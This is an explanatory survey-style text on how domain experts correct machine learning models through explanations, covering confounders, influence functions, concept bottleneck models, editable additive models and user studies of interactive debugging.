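Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. The usual method, choosing the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out images, fails here because those images may contain the same confounder, so a model that uses it can score well. In their test, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger value the model did not learn from the labels and did no better than guessing.

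### Changing the wrong evidence and keeping the label

The penalty works only for models with gradients. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, works with any classifier, because it turns each correction into ordinary training examples. It repeats these steps:

1. Fit the model to the labelled cases.
2. Choose an unlabelled case that should be informative.
3. Compute the model's answer and an explanation, for example with LIME.
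4. Show the expert the case, the answer and the explanation.
5. Collect the right label and the expert's flags on any parts that the explanation wrongly treats as relevant.
6. Turn the flags into new examples and add them to the labelled cases.

The loop ends when the budget for questions runs out or the model is good enough. In step 5, the expert has nothing to correct if the answer and the explanation are both right. If the answer is wrong, she supplies the right label but doesn't have to correct the explanation. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, she flags the parts that should not have counted.

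Ordinary labelling misses that last case. When the small model gives the sick patient a probability of 0.982, confirming the label "sick" barely changes the weights, since the loss is already close to zero. The expert can correct the explanation instead. For each part the expert flags, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the case with the same label and replaces that part with a random value, another possible value or a value from a different training case of the same class. If the expert flags $|C|$ parts, this adds $c \times |C|$ new examples.

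For the sick patient, the new example has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ and keeps the label "sick". The original weights of 1 and 3 give that label a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13, so training now has an error to reduce. Suppose we train on just this example and the original, with a learning rate of 1. After one step the weights are about 1.9 and 2.1, and after two they are 2.5 and 1.6. The model now gives the patient without the mark a 0.71 probability of being sick. Further steps bring the weight on the mark towards zero.

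The choice of cases in step 2 can make this harder. Many active learning methods select the cases where the model is least certain. A model that relies on the mark makes very confident predictions on every marked image, so the expert may see few of the cases where she could catch the mistake. It would make sense to also show her some confident predictions.

Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on pictures of clothing, again with a grey square whose shade indicated the correct answer only during training. Software simulated the expert and flagged every square correctly.

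| Correction | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One new example per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the first new example. Training accuracy fell because the model could no longer use the squares, so an engineer who looked only at that column would think the corrections had made the model worse.

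The two methods can fail in different ways. To make new examples, CAIPI needs a believable way to change the flagged part. Replacing a printed mark is easy, but removing a chest drain means filling in the lung behind it, and the contrast of a whole image can't be cut out. The penalty avoids this problem but only measures the effect of slight changes to a pixel. Suppose a model adds 3 to $z$ whenever the mark is more than half as bright as usual and subtracts 3 otherwise. Making a normal mark slightly brighter or darker doesn't change $z$, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though the model depends on the mark as much as before. An example without the mark would still produce a loss of 2.13. Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model" but also describe them as first-order approximations, which is why the penalty misses this dependence.

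### Sugar beet leaves and the gel beneath them

In these tests, the researchers had added the confounder on purpose. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues came across one in their own plant disease data, which they describe in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020). They wanted to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a destructive fungal disease of sugar beet. They sprayed plants with the spores, cut small discs from the leaves 9, 14 and 19 days later, and placed the discs on agar, a nutrient gel. Discs from untreated plants were the healthy group. A camera recorded each disc on five consecutive days at wavelengths from 380 to 1010 nanometres, a range that extends from visible light into the infrared.

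This gave 2,410 images, 504 of healthy leaves and 1,906 of leaves from infected plants. About half of the infected samples had visible spots. The team trained one network on the full range of wavelengths and another on ordinary colour images made from the same recordings. They kept all the images of a disc together when splitting the data, so that a network couldn't score well by recognising discs from its training data. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, because a model that classified every leaf as diseased would be right 79% of the time.

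The full-range network reached 99%, which looked suspicious because the task is hard and many infected leaves look healthy to the eye. The researchers therefore computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which works on a network's last convolutional layer. This layer produces coarse maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each map by how much it matters for the chosen class, adds the weighted maps together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image.

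They then grouped similar heatmaps from the whole test set and found that the network had two strategies. It used large areas of the leaf when the leaf was healthy, but the agar when the leaf was infected, even if the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones, a difference that is no use for diagnosing a beet in a field.

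A plant biologist reviewed the networks' answers and heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for an answer. The team therefore flagged every pixel outside the leaf and retrained the networks from the same starting weights. They used the loss function from Ross and colleagues, but applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer instead of to the pixels. After retraining, the full-range network used only the leaf and often focused on the spots in infected samples.

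They had no images without the confounder, so they also tested the full-range network on images in which they had replaced the agar with a uniform background.

| Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full range, original images | 99% | 95% |
| Full range, background set to the average non-leaf value | 81% | 87% |
| Full range, background set to the average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |
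| Ordinary colour, original images | 89% | 87% |

On the original images, the correction lowered accuracy by four points, because the agar did predict the label there. On the altered images, the corrected network was more accurate with both backgrounds, and the uncorrected network did no better than guessing with one of them. These figures are more convincing than the new heatmaps, because the team chose the strength of the penalty by looking at heatmaps. But the altered images are artificial, so some of the change in accuracy could come from their odd appearance.

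The correction only partly worked for the network trained on ordinary colour images, which still used the background to some extent under every setting the team tried. The full-range network could use other evidence, because healthy and diseased leaves differ at wavelengths that ordinary colour images don't record. An expert can flag the wrong evidence, but the images have to contain enough good evidence to replace it.

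The study also shows that an expert may need to do very little. Software turned one general remark about the background into flags for every image, since it only needed the outline of the leaf. But the study describes the interaction as simulated, and the biologist did not go through repeated rounds of checking and correcting. A confounder that lies on top of the relevant area, as a chest drain often does, would take much more work to outline.

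Schramowski and colleagues also surveyed 106 people online about trust, using a much simpler task. The participants watched an AI learn to classify black-and-white images of nine pixels, where an image was positive if both top corners were white. Over 30 images, its accuracy rose in three stages to 100%. One group saw only the AI's answers and the correct labels. Another also saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and a third saw explanations that settled on a wrong one.

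The group that saw wrong explanations trusted the AI less than either of the other groups did, although the AI gave all three groups the same answers. Their belief that it had learned the right rule didn't rise significantly even when every answer was correct. Right explanations did not significantly increase overall trust compared with no explanations. Evidently, people can trust a model less for its bad reasons even when its answers are perfect. But these participants knew the rule, and nine pixels are easy to check.

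### Confounders that the expert does not suspect

An expert can correct a flaw in the evidence only if she notices it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone detect a spurious correlation without knowing what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one class. The images were hand X-rays to be sorted by bone age, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of dogs.

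They also checked that the models used the signals. A model counted as confounded if adding the signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the target class. It counted as normal if this happened to fewer than 10% of the images for every signal. They could then compare heatmaps from models known to be confounded with heatmaps from models known to be normal. They used a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 strong.

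The table shows the scores for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Comparison | Input gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded model on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Confounded model and normal model, both on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |
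| Normal model on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps highlight the tag if the expert looks at a tagged image. In the second row, a high score is bad because it means a confounded model looks normal when the tag is absent. The last row shows that the heatmaps also highlighted the tag to a fair degree for models that ignored it, so they would raise false alarms. With the blurred background, all the heatmap methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

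They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some participants knew about the possible planted signals. Besides heatmaps, the study tested an explanation that ranks training images by their influence and another that measures the model's reliance on a concept. The table gives the median ratings.

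| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Confounded model, not warned | Confounded model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

No group clearly rejected the confounded model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected it with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people can use these explanations to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, but can't rely on them to notice a signal they don't already suspect.

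I think this is right about heatmaps as a general safety check, but the results are less discouraging for an expert who is teaching a model. People who saw heatmaps without a warning rated the normal model 4 and the confounded model 3, while people who saw no explanations rated both 4. A rating of 3 wouldn't stop anyone from using the model, but it might make a teacher examine the model again.

The second row of the similarity table also describes an expert who never sees a tagged image, which could happen if she inspects a finished model on images from a new hospital. An expert who labels the training data will see many tagged images, because the tag is a problem only when it is common in that data. In the sugar beet case, for example, every image contained agar. Nobody could have seen the difference in the agar's reflectance at invisible wavelengths, but it was easy to see that the network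 was using the wrong part of the image. A confounder spread across the leaf would have been far harder to catch.

False alarms are also less serious for a teacher than for an inspector. If a heatmap highlights a tag that the model ignores, an inspector may reject a sound model. A teacher who flags the tag wastes some time, but penalizing the model for using it should do little harm.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), argues in direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. On images of simple shapes, made-up heatmaps that perfectly exposed a confounder scored 1.00 on the test for a known signal, but heatmaps of random noise scored 0.965. The paper proposes instead measuring how well a second classifier can tell from an explanation whether a model is confounded.

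They trained 100 confounded and 100 normal models for each signal, trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on those from the other 30 of each. Guessing would be right half the time. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another. On the second set, it did almost as well with heatmaps of images from unrelated classes that lacked the planted signal, even though the researchers could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

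So the heatmaps can contain information that people can't see. This may not solve the problem of the unknown confounder, because the second classifier had learned from dozens of models with exactly the same planted signal. Somebody has to know about a confounder to build those models, so an expert who has one X-ray classifier and doesn't suspect a confounder couldn't build them.

Ross and colleagues had already suggested an approach that doesn't require the expert to suspect a problem in advance. They train a model, automatically flag the inputs it relied on most, and train another model that has to use different evidence. After a few rounds, the expert has several models to choose from, each accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained without the squares, without anyone having identified the squares as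 a problem. By the last round, however, the models had started to use the squares again in some cases. The expert still has to recognise a good reason, but comparing two heatmaps may be easier than judging one on its own.

Work from 2026 changes what experts judge and how to check their corrections. The feature overlays in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* let an expert's verdict on one feature cover many images. Penalizing an explanation can produce a cleaner heatmap while the model still relies on the confounder. Measuring that reliance directly, as Zhao and colleagues did for chest drains, is therefore a better test of a correction than a second heatmap.

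## How can an expert correct a model through its examples, concepts or rules?

A heatmap shows which pixels influenced a model's answer but not what the model detected in them. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a red sports car. The model may have relied on the presence of a car, the type of car or its colour. An expert who can't tell which doesn't know what to correct. She may do better with the training cases that influenced an answer, a list of named concepts, or the rules and curves that turn measurements into answers.

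### The training cases behind an answer

Suppose a classifier labels a healthy patient's chest X-ray as diseased. One possible cause is a mislabeled X-ray in the training data. To find it, engineers could remove one training case at a time, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but that would mean retraining once for every case. *Influence functions* estimate how removing a case would change the answer, without retraining. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

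Let $n$ be the number of training cases and $\ell(z)$ the loss on case $z$. If training had left out case $z_k$, the loss on case $z$ would have changed by about

$$\Delta\ell(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z_k)$ gives the strength and direction of the training case's pull on the model's weights. The Hessian, $H$, measures the curvature of the average training loss. Where the loss curves steeply, the other cases hold the weights in place, so $H^{-1}$ makes the estimated movement small. The factor $1/n$ is one case's share of that average. Together, these three terms estimate how removing the training case would move the weights, and $\nabla\ell(z)$ converts that movement into a change in the loss on $z$. If the result is negative, the model would do better on $z$ without the training case.

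For example, a model might have a single weight, $\theta$, and predict a hospital stay of $\theta$ days for every patient. Its loss is half the squared error. Five past patients stayed 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 days, so training sets $\theta$ to their average, 4. For the patient who stayed 10 days, the gradient is $4 - 10 = -6$ and the curvature is 1, so leaving him out should lower $\theta$ by about $6/5$, or 1.2. Retraining without him lowers it by 1.5. The estimate is 20% too small, but with 500 patients it would be only 0.2% too small.

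For a new patient who stayed 2 days, the formula implies that leaving out a past patient who stayed 2 days would raise the loss on her case by 0.8, leaving out one who stayed 3 days would raise it by 0.4, and leaving out the one who stayed 10 days would lower it by 2.4. An expert who checks the most harmful examples first would start with the 10-day patient's file. If the 10 is a typing error for 1, correcting it lowers $\theta$ to 2.2.

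Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) built such a ranking into CINCER, a labelling program described in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*. When a new labelled case arrives, the program takes the model's probability for its own answer and subtracts its probability for the expert's label. In the experiments, it queried the label if the difference was 0.2 or more.

Say the radiologist labels an X-ray "healthy", while the model gives "sick" a probability of 0.85 and "healthy" 0.15. The difference is 0.70, so the program asks her to check. It also searches the old X-rays labelled "sick" for the one whose removal would most increase the probability of "healthy", and shows her both images. If the old image shows a collapsed lung, her new label is probably a mistake. If it shows a healthy chest, she corrects the old label, which removes one cause of the model's error.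 She can change either label or both before the model retrains. Without the old image, she could only have confirmed her own label, and the wrong old label would have stayed in the data.

To test CINCER, Teso and colleagues randomly corrupted 20% of the training labels in five datasets, including tumour measurements, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. CINCER cleaned 33% to 80% more labels than versions that showed no old cases or deleted them instead of relabelling them. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, while the other methods found 50%, and only about 5% of its questions concerned two correct labels.

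Random errors are an easy test, however. A radiologist who regularly mistakes skin folds for collapsed lungs gives hundreds of images the same wrong label, and correcting one changes little. Evidence from real experts is also limited. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 studies of human debugging of language-processing models. Three of them dealt with wrong labels, and all three simulated the person.

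A correctly labeled training case can also mislead a model. In HILDIF, a method that Zylberajch and colleagues published in 2021, a person judges a case's influence instead of its label. Their model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The person sees the training examples that most influenced a prediction and rates how relevant each one is. The software then makes new versions of the relevant examples by replacing words with synonyms, which gives those examples more weight when the model is retrained. Real participants tried this method.

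### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

The influence formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. The loss of a deep network has a more complicated shape, and developers often stop training early, so the curvature can be close to zero or negative in some directions. In the hospital example, the estimate divides by a curvature of 1. With a curvature of 0.01, the same patient would seem to matter 100 times as much. With −0.01, the sign would also flip, and the most harmful case would look like the most helpful one.

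*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate influence estimates for small image networks but often wrong ones for very deep and wide networks such as ResNet-50. The estimates were highly imprecise on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. Slightly changing the image being explained also changes $\nabla\ell(z)$. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that this makes influence less stable as the number of inputs grows, and an X-ray has far more inputs than a table of blood results.

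Researchers have not settled how much of the problem lies in the estimates themselves. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) consider the cause unclear and re-examine how researchers validate the estimates.

CINCER had the same trouble, even with small networks. Teso and colleagues therefore replaced $H$ with the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients with themselves and so can't have negative curvature. They computed it only for the network's top layer. This version usually placed more of the mislabelled cases among its first five or ten suggestions than the standard estimate did.

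An expert can work without the exact number if she has a short list that includes the bad label, since she can judge for herself whether a label is wrong. If the list instead shows five correct labels, she may wrongly believe that the rest of the data are clean.

### Correcting a named concept

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts named concepts first and then works out its answer from them. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

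$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ is the list of concept scores and $y$ is the answer. The first part, $\phi$, is usually a neural network that nobody can interpret. The second part, $\psi$, can be a simple weighted sum.

Suppose a model that detects collapsed lungs uses two concepts. It multiplies their scores by 4 and 3, adds the results and subtracts 4, then converts the total into a probability as the small model with the hospital mark did. On one X-ray, a fold of skin has left a line that looks like the edge of a lung.

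| | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung edge away from the chest wall | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| No blood vessels beyond the edge | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Constant | | | −4 | −4 |
| Total | | | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| Probability of a collapsed lung | | | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The doctor recognises the skin fold and sets the first score to 0. The probability falls from 0.80 to 0.10, and the diagnosis changes from sick to healthy. She corrected only that score, and she can see exactly why the diagnosis changed.

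This correction applies to one patient. It leaves the weights of $\phi$ unchanged, so the model will probably make the same mistake on the next skin fold. To teach it the difference, developers have to add the image and the corrected score to the training data and retrain $\phi$. Training uses one loss for the concept scores and another for the final answer, and the doctor's correction enters through the concept loss. Retraining may help with other skin folds, but it may also lower the score for some real lung edges, so the developers need to test the new model on both. The doctor could instead ask them to change a weight in $\psi$, which would affect every patient.

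With this design, experts have to label every concept in every image before they can correct the model. For 20 concepts and 1,000 images, that means 20,000 concept labels in addition to the diagnoses.

Correcting a score also works properly only if the score represents only the concept it is named after. A number between 0 and 1 can hold more information than the answer to one yes-or-no question, and training on the diagnosis rewards $\phi$ for using the score to carry extra information that helps predict the disease. Suppose the disease is again correlated with a hospital's printed mark. The network could give a visible lung edge a score of 0.95 on images with the mark and 0.80 on images without it. If $\psi$ multiplies this score by 20 and subtracts 17, the patient with the mark gets a probability of 0.88 and the patient without it gets 0.27, even though their lungs look the same and a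 doctor would read both scores as "yes".

This is *leakage*, where the concept scores carry information about more than the concepts they are named after. The doctor has no reason to question a score of 0.80 for an edge that she can see, so she misses the mistake. One way to check for leakage is to round the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach $\psi$. In this example, both patients then get a probability of 0.95. If rounding lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary test images, the model may have been using more than the named concepts, although rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about a faint edge.

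Developers can reduce leakage by training $\phi$ on the concept labels alone, so that training doesn't reward hidden clues to the diagnosis. The model may then be less accurate, because a short list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues instead added a separate channel to image-generating models for whatever the named concepts leave out, with a penalty to discourage the channel from duplicating information in the concepts.

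### Redrawing a curve

Many medical models work from a table of measurements, which makes them easier to open up. A *generalized additive model* learns a separate curve for each measurement and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, $x_j$ is a measurement such as temperature and $f_j$ is its curve. An expert can view each curve as a graph and redraw part of it without changing the others. If she raises part of a curve by 0.5, the predicted odds rise by a factor of about 1.65 for every patient whose measurement falls in that range, whatever their other measurements.

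Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, a program for editing such curves with a mouse. Their paper, *Interpretability, Then What?*, describes how two physicians on the team used it. One had trained a model on data from 26,564 children to predict which would receive treatment for sepsis. Its inputs were seven measurements and 83 keywords from the notes on why each child had come in.

The model's risk curve rose with fever but dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors delay treatment in this range to see whether medicine brings the fever down. The dip could make a very ill child look healthier than they were, so the physician flattened it. The physician also removed a peak at 96°F, because that temperature is not physiologically more dangerous than 95°F.

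Above the normal breathing rate, risk should only rise, but the model's curve dipped in places. A straight line would have removed the dips, but it would also have erased a plateau that covers many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, most of whom don't need treatment for sepsis. The physician chose a tool that made the smallest change needed to stop the curve from falling. For very low blood pressure, the team raised the predicted risk even though many such readings are measurement errors. They accepted more false alarms because missing a case of sepsis is worse.

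A second model predicted deaths among 14,199 patients with pneumonia. It gave people over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, perhaps because the data included so few people over 100. The team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. The program showed that this edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and turned two correct predictions into false alarms among the 28 patients affected. It also showed that these patients were disproportionately women, so a bad edit would mostly harm women.

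The same model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma probably did survive more often, because doctors treated them sooner and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could deny them the care that had kept them alive. The team set the effect of asthma to zero. Test accuracy can't show whether this was right, because the test patients with asthma had received the same early care. The edit could also be incomplete. If a model has a separate input for asthma medicine, the curve for that input may still lower the predicted risk for the same patients.

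So the result depends heavily on the editor's judgement. When seven data scientists tried the program on a model of loan repayment, they disagreed about a curve that predicted a lower chance of repayment for people with very little debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one so that the model wouldn't penalize people for having no debt. The other worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The program records every edit and can undo it, which helps with accountability but doesn't show that an edit is correct. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital, but they hadn't yet measured how such edits affect patients.

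### Editing a rule

Experts can also edit written rules, such as "approve the loan if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". The rules may be the model itself or a simplified description of a black-box model. If they are a description, editing them doesn't change the model until software applies the edits to it.

The overview by Teso and colleagues describes two ways to apply an expert's changes to a model's rules. Overlay, a method by Daly and colleagues, adjusts the model's inputs without changing the model. Suppose the model approves people over 26 and the expert raises the limit to 30. When a 28-year-old applies, the software can give the model a lower age, such as 25, so that it doesn't approve the applicant. This works as a temporary patch, but the results get worse as the expert's rules move further from the model's behaviour. FROTE, a method by Alkan and colleagues, can handle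 larger changes because it generates artificial cases that follow the new rule and retrains the model on them.

Two experts may write contradictory rules, so somebody has to resolve the conflict. Most rule editors also work only with the original inputs. Experts can easily write rules about an input such as age, but a rule about a single pixel is useless, so an image model needs concepts before an expert can write rules for it.

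### Effort, reach and side effects

| Correction | Expert's effort | Reach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a training case | Check one or two cases per question | Cases that the model treats as similar, after retraining | The ranking misses other bad labels |
| Override a concept score | Check the scores for one case | That case only | The score carries other information |
| Retrain on corrected concepts | Label concepts in many cases | Other cases that involve the concept | Scores that were right get worse |
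| Redraw a curve | Inspect one graph per input | Every case in that range | Harm to patients the expert didn't think of |
| Edit a rule | Check the rule and its conflicts | Every case the rule covers | A clash with other rules or with the model beneath |

Corrections that apply to many cases save the most work. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that explaining one case at a time takes a lot of effort because someone has to inspect each explanation. But a careless edit to a curve is wrong for every patient in its range, not just the one patient an override would affect.

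The right method often depends on the mistake. The pneumonia model drew the wrong conclusion from asthma, so the team had to change the curve. The labels were correct, since the patients with asthma really had survived, and a doctor who checked "has asthma" as a concept would have found the score correct too. When an X-ray is mislabelled, the expert needs to find that case, because redrawing a curve would only hide the error.

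### Readable concepts in language models

A language model has no short list of measurements, so an expert can edit it in these ways only if someone builds the concepts in. Sun and colleagues did this in *Concept bottleneck large language models* (2025), and the company Guide Labs followed with Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. Guide Labs' chief executive, Julius Adebayo, also led the study of heatmaps and planted hospital tags.

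Just before Steerling-8B chooses its next words, it splits its internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, adds up the contributions of about 33,000 named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, does the same for roughly 100,000 concepts that the model found during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Each possible word's score is a weighted sum of these parts, so software can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed. A user can also strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

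The sum is exact, but a concept's name can still be wrong. The equation also doesn't force information through the named concepts, because the remainder $\varepsilon$ makes up any difference. Guide Labs randomly drops parts of the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

Domain experts didn't supply the concept labels either. Software extracted the concepts from millions of documents and labelled about 11 billion passages. In a small study by Guide Labs, people rated how well a concept's name fitted the words most associated with it. The software's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by people scored 3.50. This suggests the names are readable, but it doesn't show whether a cardiologist would have chosen the same concepts.

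Steerling-8B can also look up training text similar to what it has just written. At this scale, that takes much less computation than an influence function. However, finding a similar passage doesn't show how the answer would change if that passage were missing from the training data.

The claims about performance come from the developer. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, a company post updated in March 2026, Adebayo (2024) says that suppressing the responsible concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%.

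Researchers outside the company got much worse results on a medical task. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Steerling-8B on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. The researchers then changed the scores of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. The table shows the results on the physician-written cases.

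| Change to the concept scores | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high level from correct detections | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. It is also odd that switching hazard concepts off helped the model detect hazards at all. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general, and that most of the information behind the answer bypassed the named concepts. This problem would be closely related to leakage. The concepts' names may be accurate, but correcting the concepts has little effect.

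As further evidence, they report that 99.92% of the concept scores were below 0.01. But with 33,732 concepts, that still leaves about 27 active per case, and a short message about a patient may not involve many more. The hazard concepts scored almost the same in detected and missed cases, with an average difference of 0.002, which is stronger evidence.

The test also put the method at a disadvantage. Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely do the task before anyone changed its concepts. Correcting a concept can't help much if the rest of the model hasn't learned what that concept implies. The scoring was also rough, because software searched the answers for words that signal urgency. And the 20 concepts were chosen statistically, whereas a doctor would read their names and correct only those that were wrong for the patient. Her corrections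 might work better, but she could hardly check 33,732 scores for each patient, so she would depend on software to show her the few that matter.

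## Do people teach better when they can see the model's reasons?

In many of the tests described so far, software simulated the expert and flagged every planted square correctly. A real expert may lose patience, overlook a bad reason, misread a heatmap or make a correction that fixes one case and makes ten others worse. Only experiments with people can show whether seeing the model's reasons improves teaching, and their results are mixed.

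### An email program that shows its reasons

The clearest gain comes from EluciDebug, an email program that Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They give the example of Alice, who wants messages from her colleague Bob filed by topic. If she drags one of his messages about hockey into the "sports" folder, an ordinary program has no way to determine whether her reason was the hockey or Bob. In *explanatory debugging*, the program shows her the words it used to make its decision, and she corrects them.

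Kulesza and colleagues set out principles for both sides of this exchange. An explanation should be *sound*, meaning it doesn't describe the model as simpler than it is. It should also be *complete*, meaning it includes everything the model uses, but it shouldn't overwhelm the reader. These aims conflict in a large model. Describing a neural network as a decision tree is unsound, and listing the top ten words of a model that uses 10,000 is incomplete. EluciDebug avoids the conflict by starting with a model that uses only ten words. In the researchers' tests, a model with 50 words did no better.

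The user should be able to correct the program by editing its explanation directly, undo any edit, and see the effect of even a small one. The program should never ignore her feedback.

EluciDebug uses a *naive Bayes* classifier, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. The probability that message $d$ belongs in folder $c$ is proportional to

$$\Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

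Here $\Pr(c)$ is the folder's share of the training messages, and $f_n$ is the number of times that word $w_n$ occurs in the message. The program estimates the probability of each word from the messages already in the folder:

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in those messages. The *pseudo-count*, $p_{nc}$, adds imaginary occurrences, normally one. Without it, a single word that had never occurred in a folder would make the whole product zero.

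The program draws a bar for each word in each folder, and the user drags a bar upwards to raise that word's pseudo-count. Suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size, and the program's ten words occur a total of 90 times in each. "Ice" occurs once in hockey and never in baseball, while "player" occurs nine times in each. The user raises the pseudo-count of "ice" in the hockey folder from 1 to 9.

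| Word | Probability in hockey | Probability in baseball | Chance that a message with only this word is about hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ice", before | (1 + 1)/100 = 0.020 | (1 + 0)/100 = 0.010 | 0.67 |
| "Ice", after | (9 + 1)/108 = 0.093 | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| "Player", before | (1 + 9)/100 = 0.100 | (1 + 9)/100 = 0.100 | 0.50 |
| "Player", after | (1 + 9)/108 = 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.48 |

Her one drag has roughly the same effect as labelling eight more hockey messages that mention ice. If later labels double the real count of "ice" in the folder, the program doubles the pseudo-count too, so her correction keeps its influence.

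The edit also affects words she didn't change. The probabilities in a folder must add up to 1, so raising one word's probability lowers all the others. "Player" is now slight evidence for baseball. For a message that uses "player" four times and none of the other nine words, the chance of hockey falls from 0.50 to 0.42.

### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. The program started with five labelled hockey messages, five labelled baseball messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version that showed no explanations and only let them label messages.

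The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. It combines *precision*, the share of messages in a folder that belong there, with *recall*, the share of messages that belong in the folder that the classifier finds.

| Average per person | Explanations and word edits | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
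| Score on a test of how the program works (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with the full program did better with about a quarter of the labels. On average, they also added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the weight of words 18.3 times. Most of the words they removed were among the ten that the program started with.

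The order reverses in the last row, which Kulesza and colleagues calculated after the experiment using only the labels and ignoring the word edits. The row therefore compares the value of 47 labels with that of 182. If labels are quick and cheap to produce, an expert may do better to supply many of them to a model that uses every word, but a radiologist's labels are slow and expensive.

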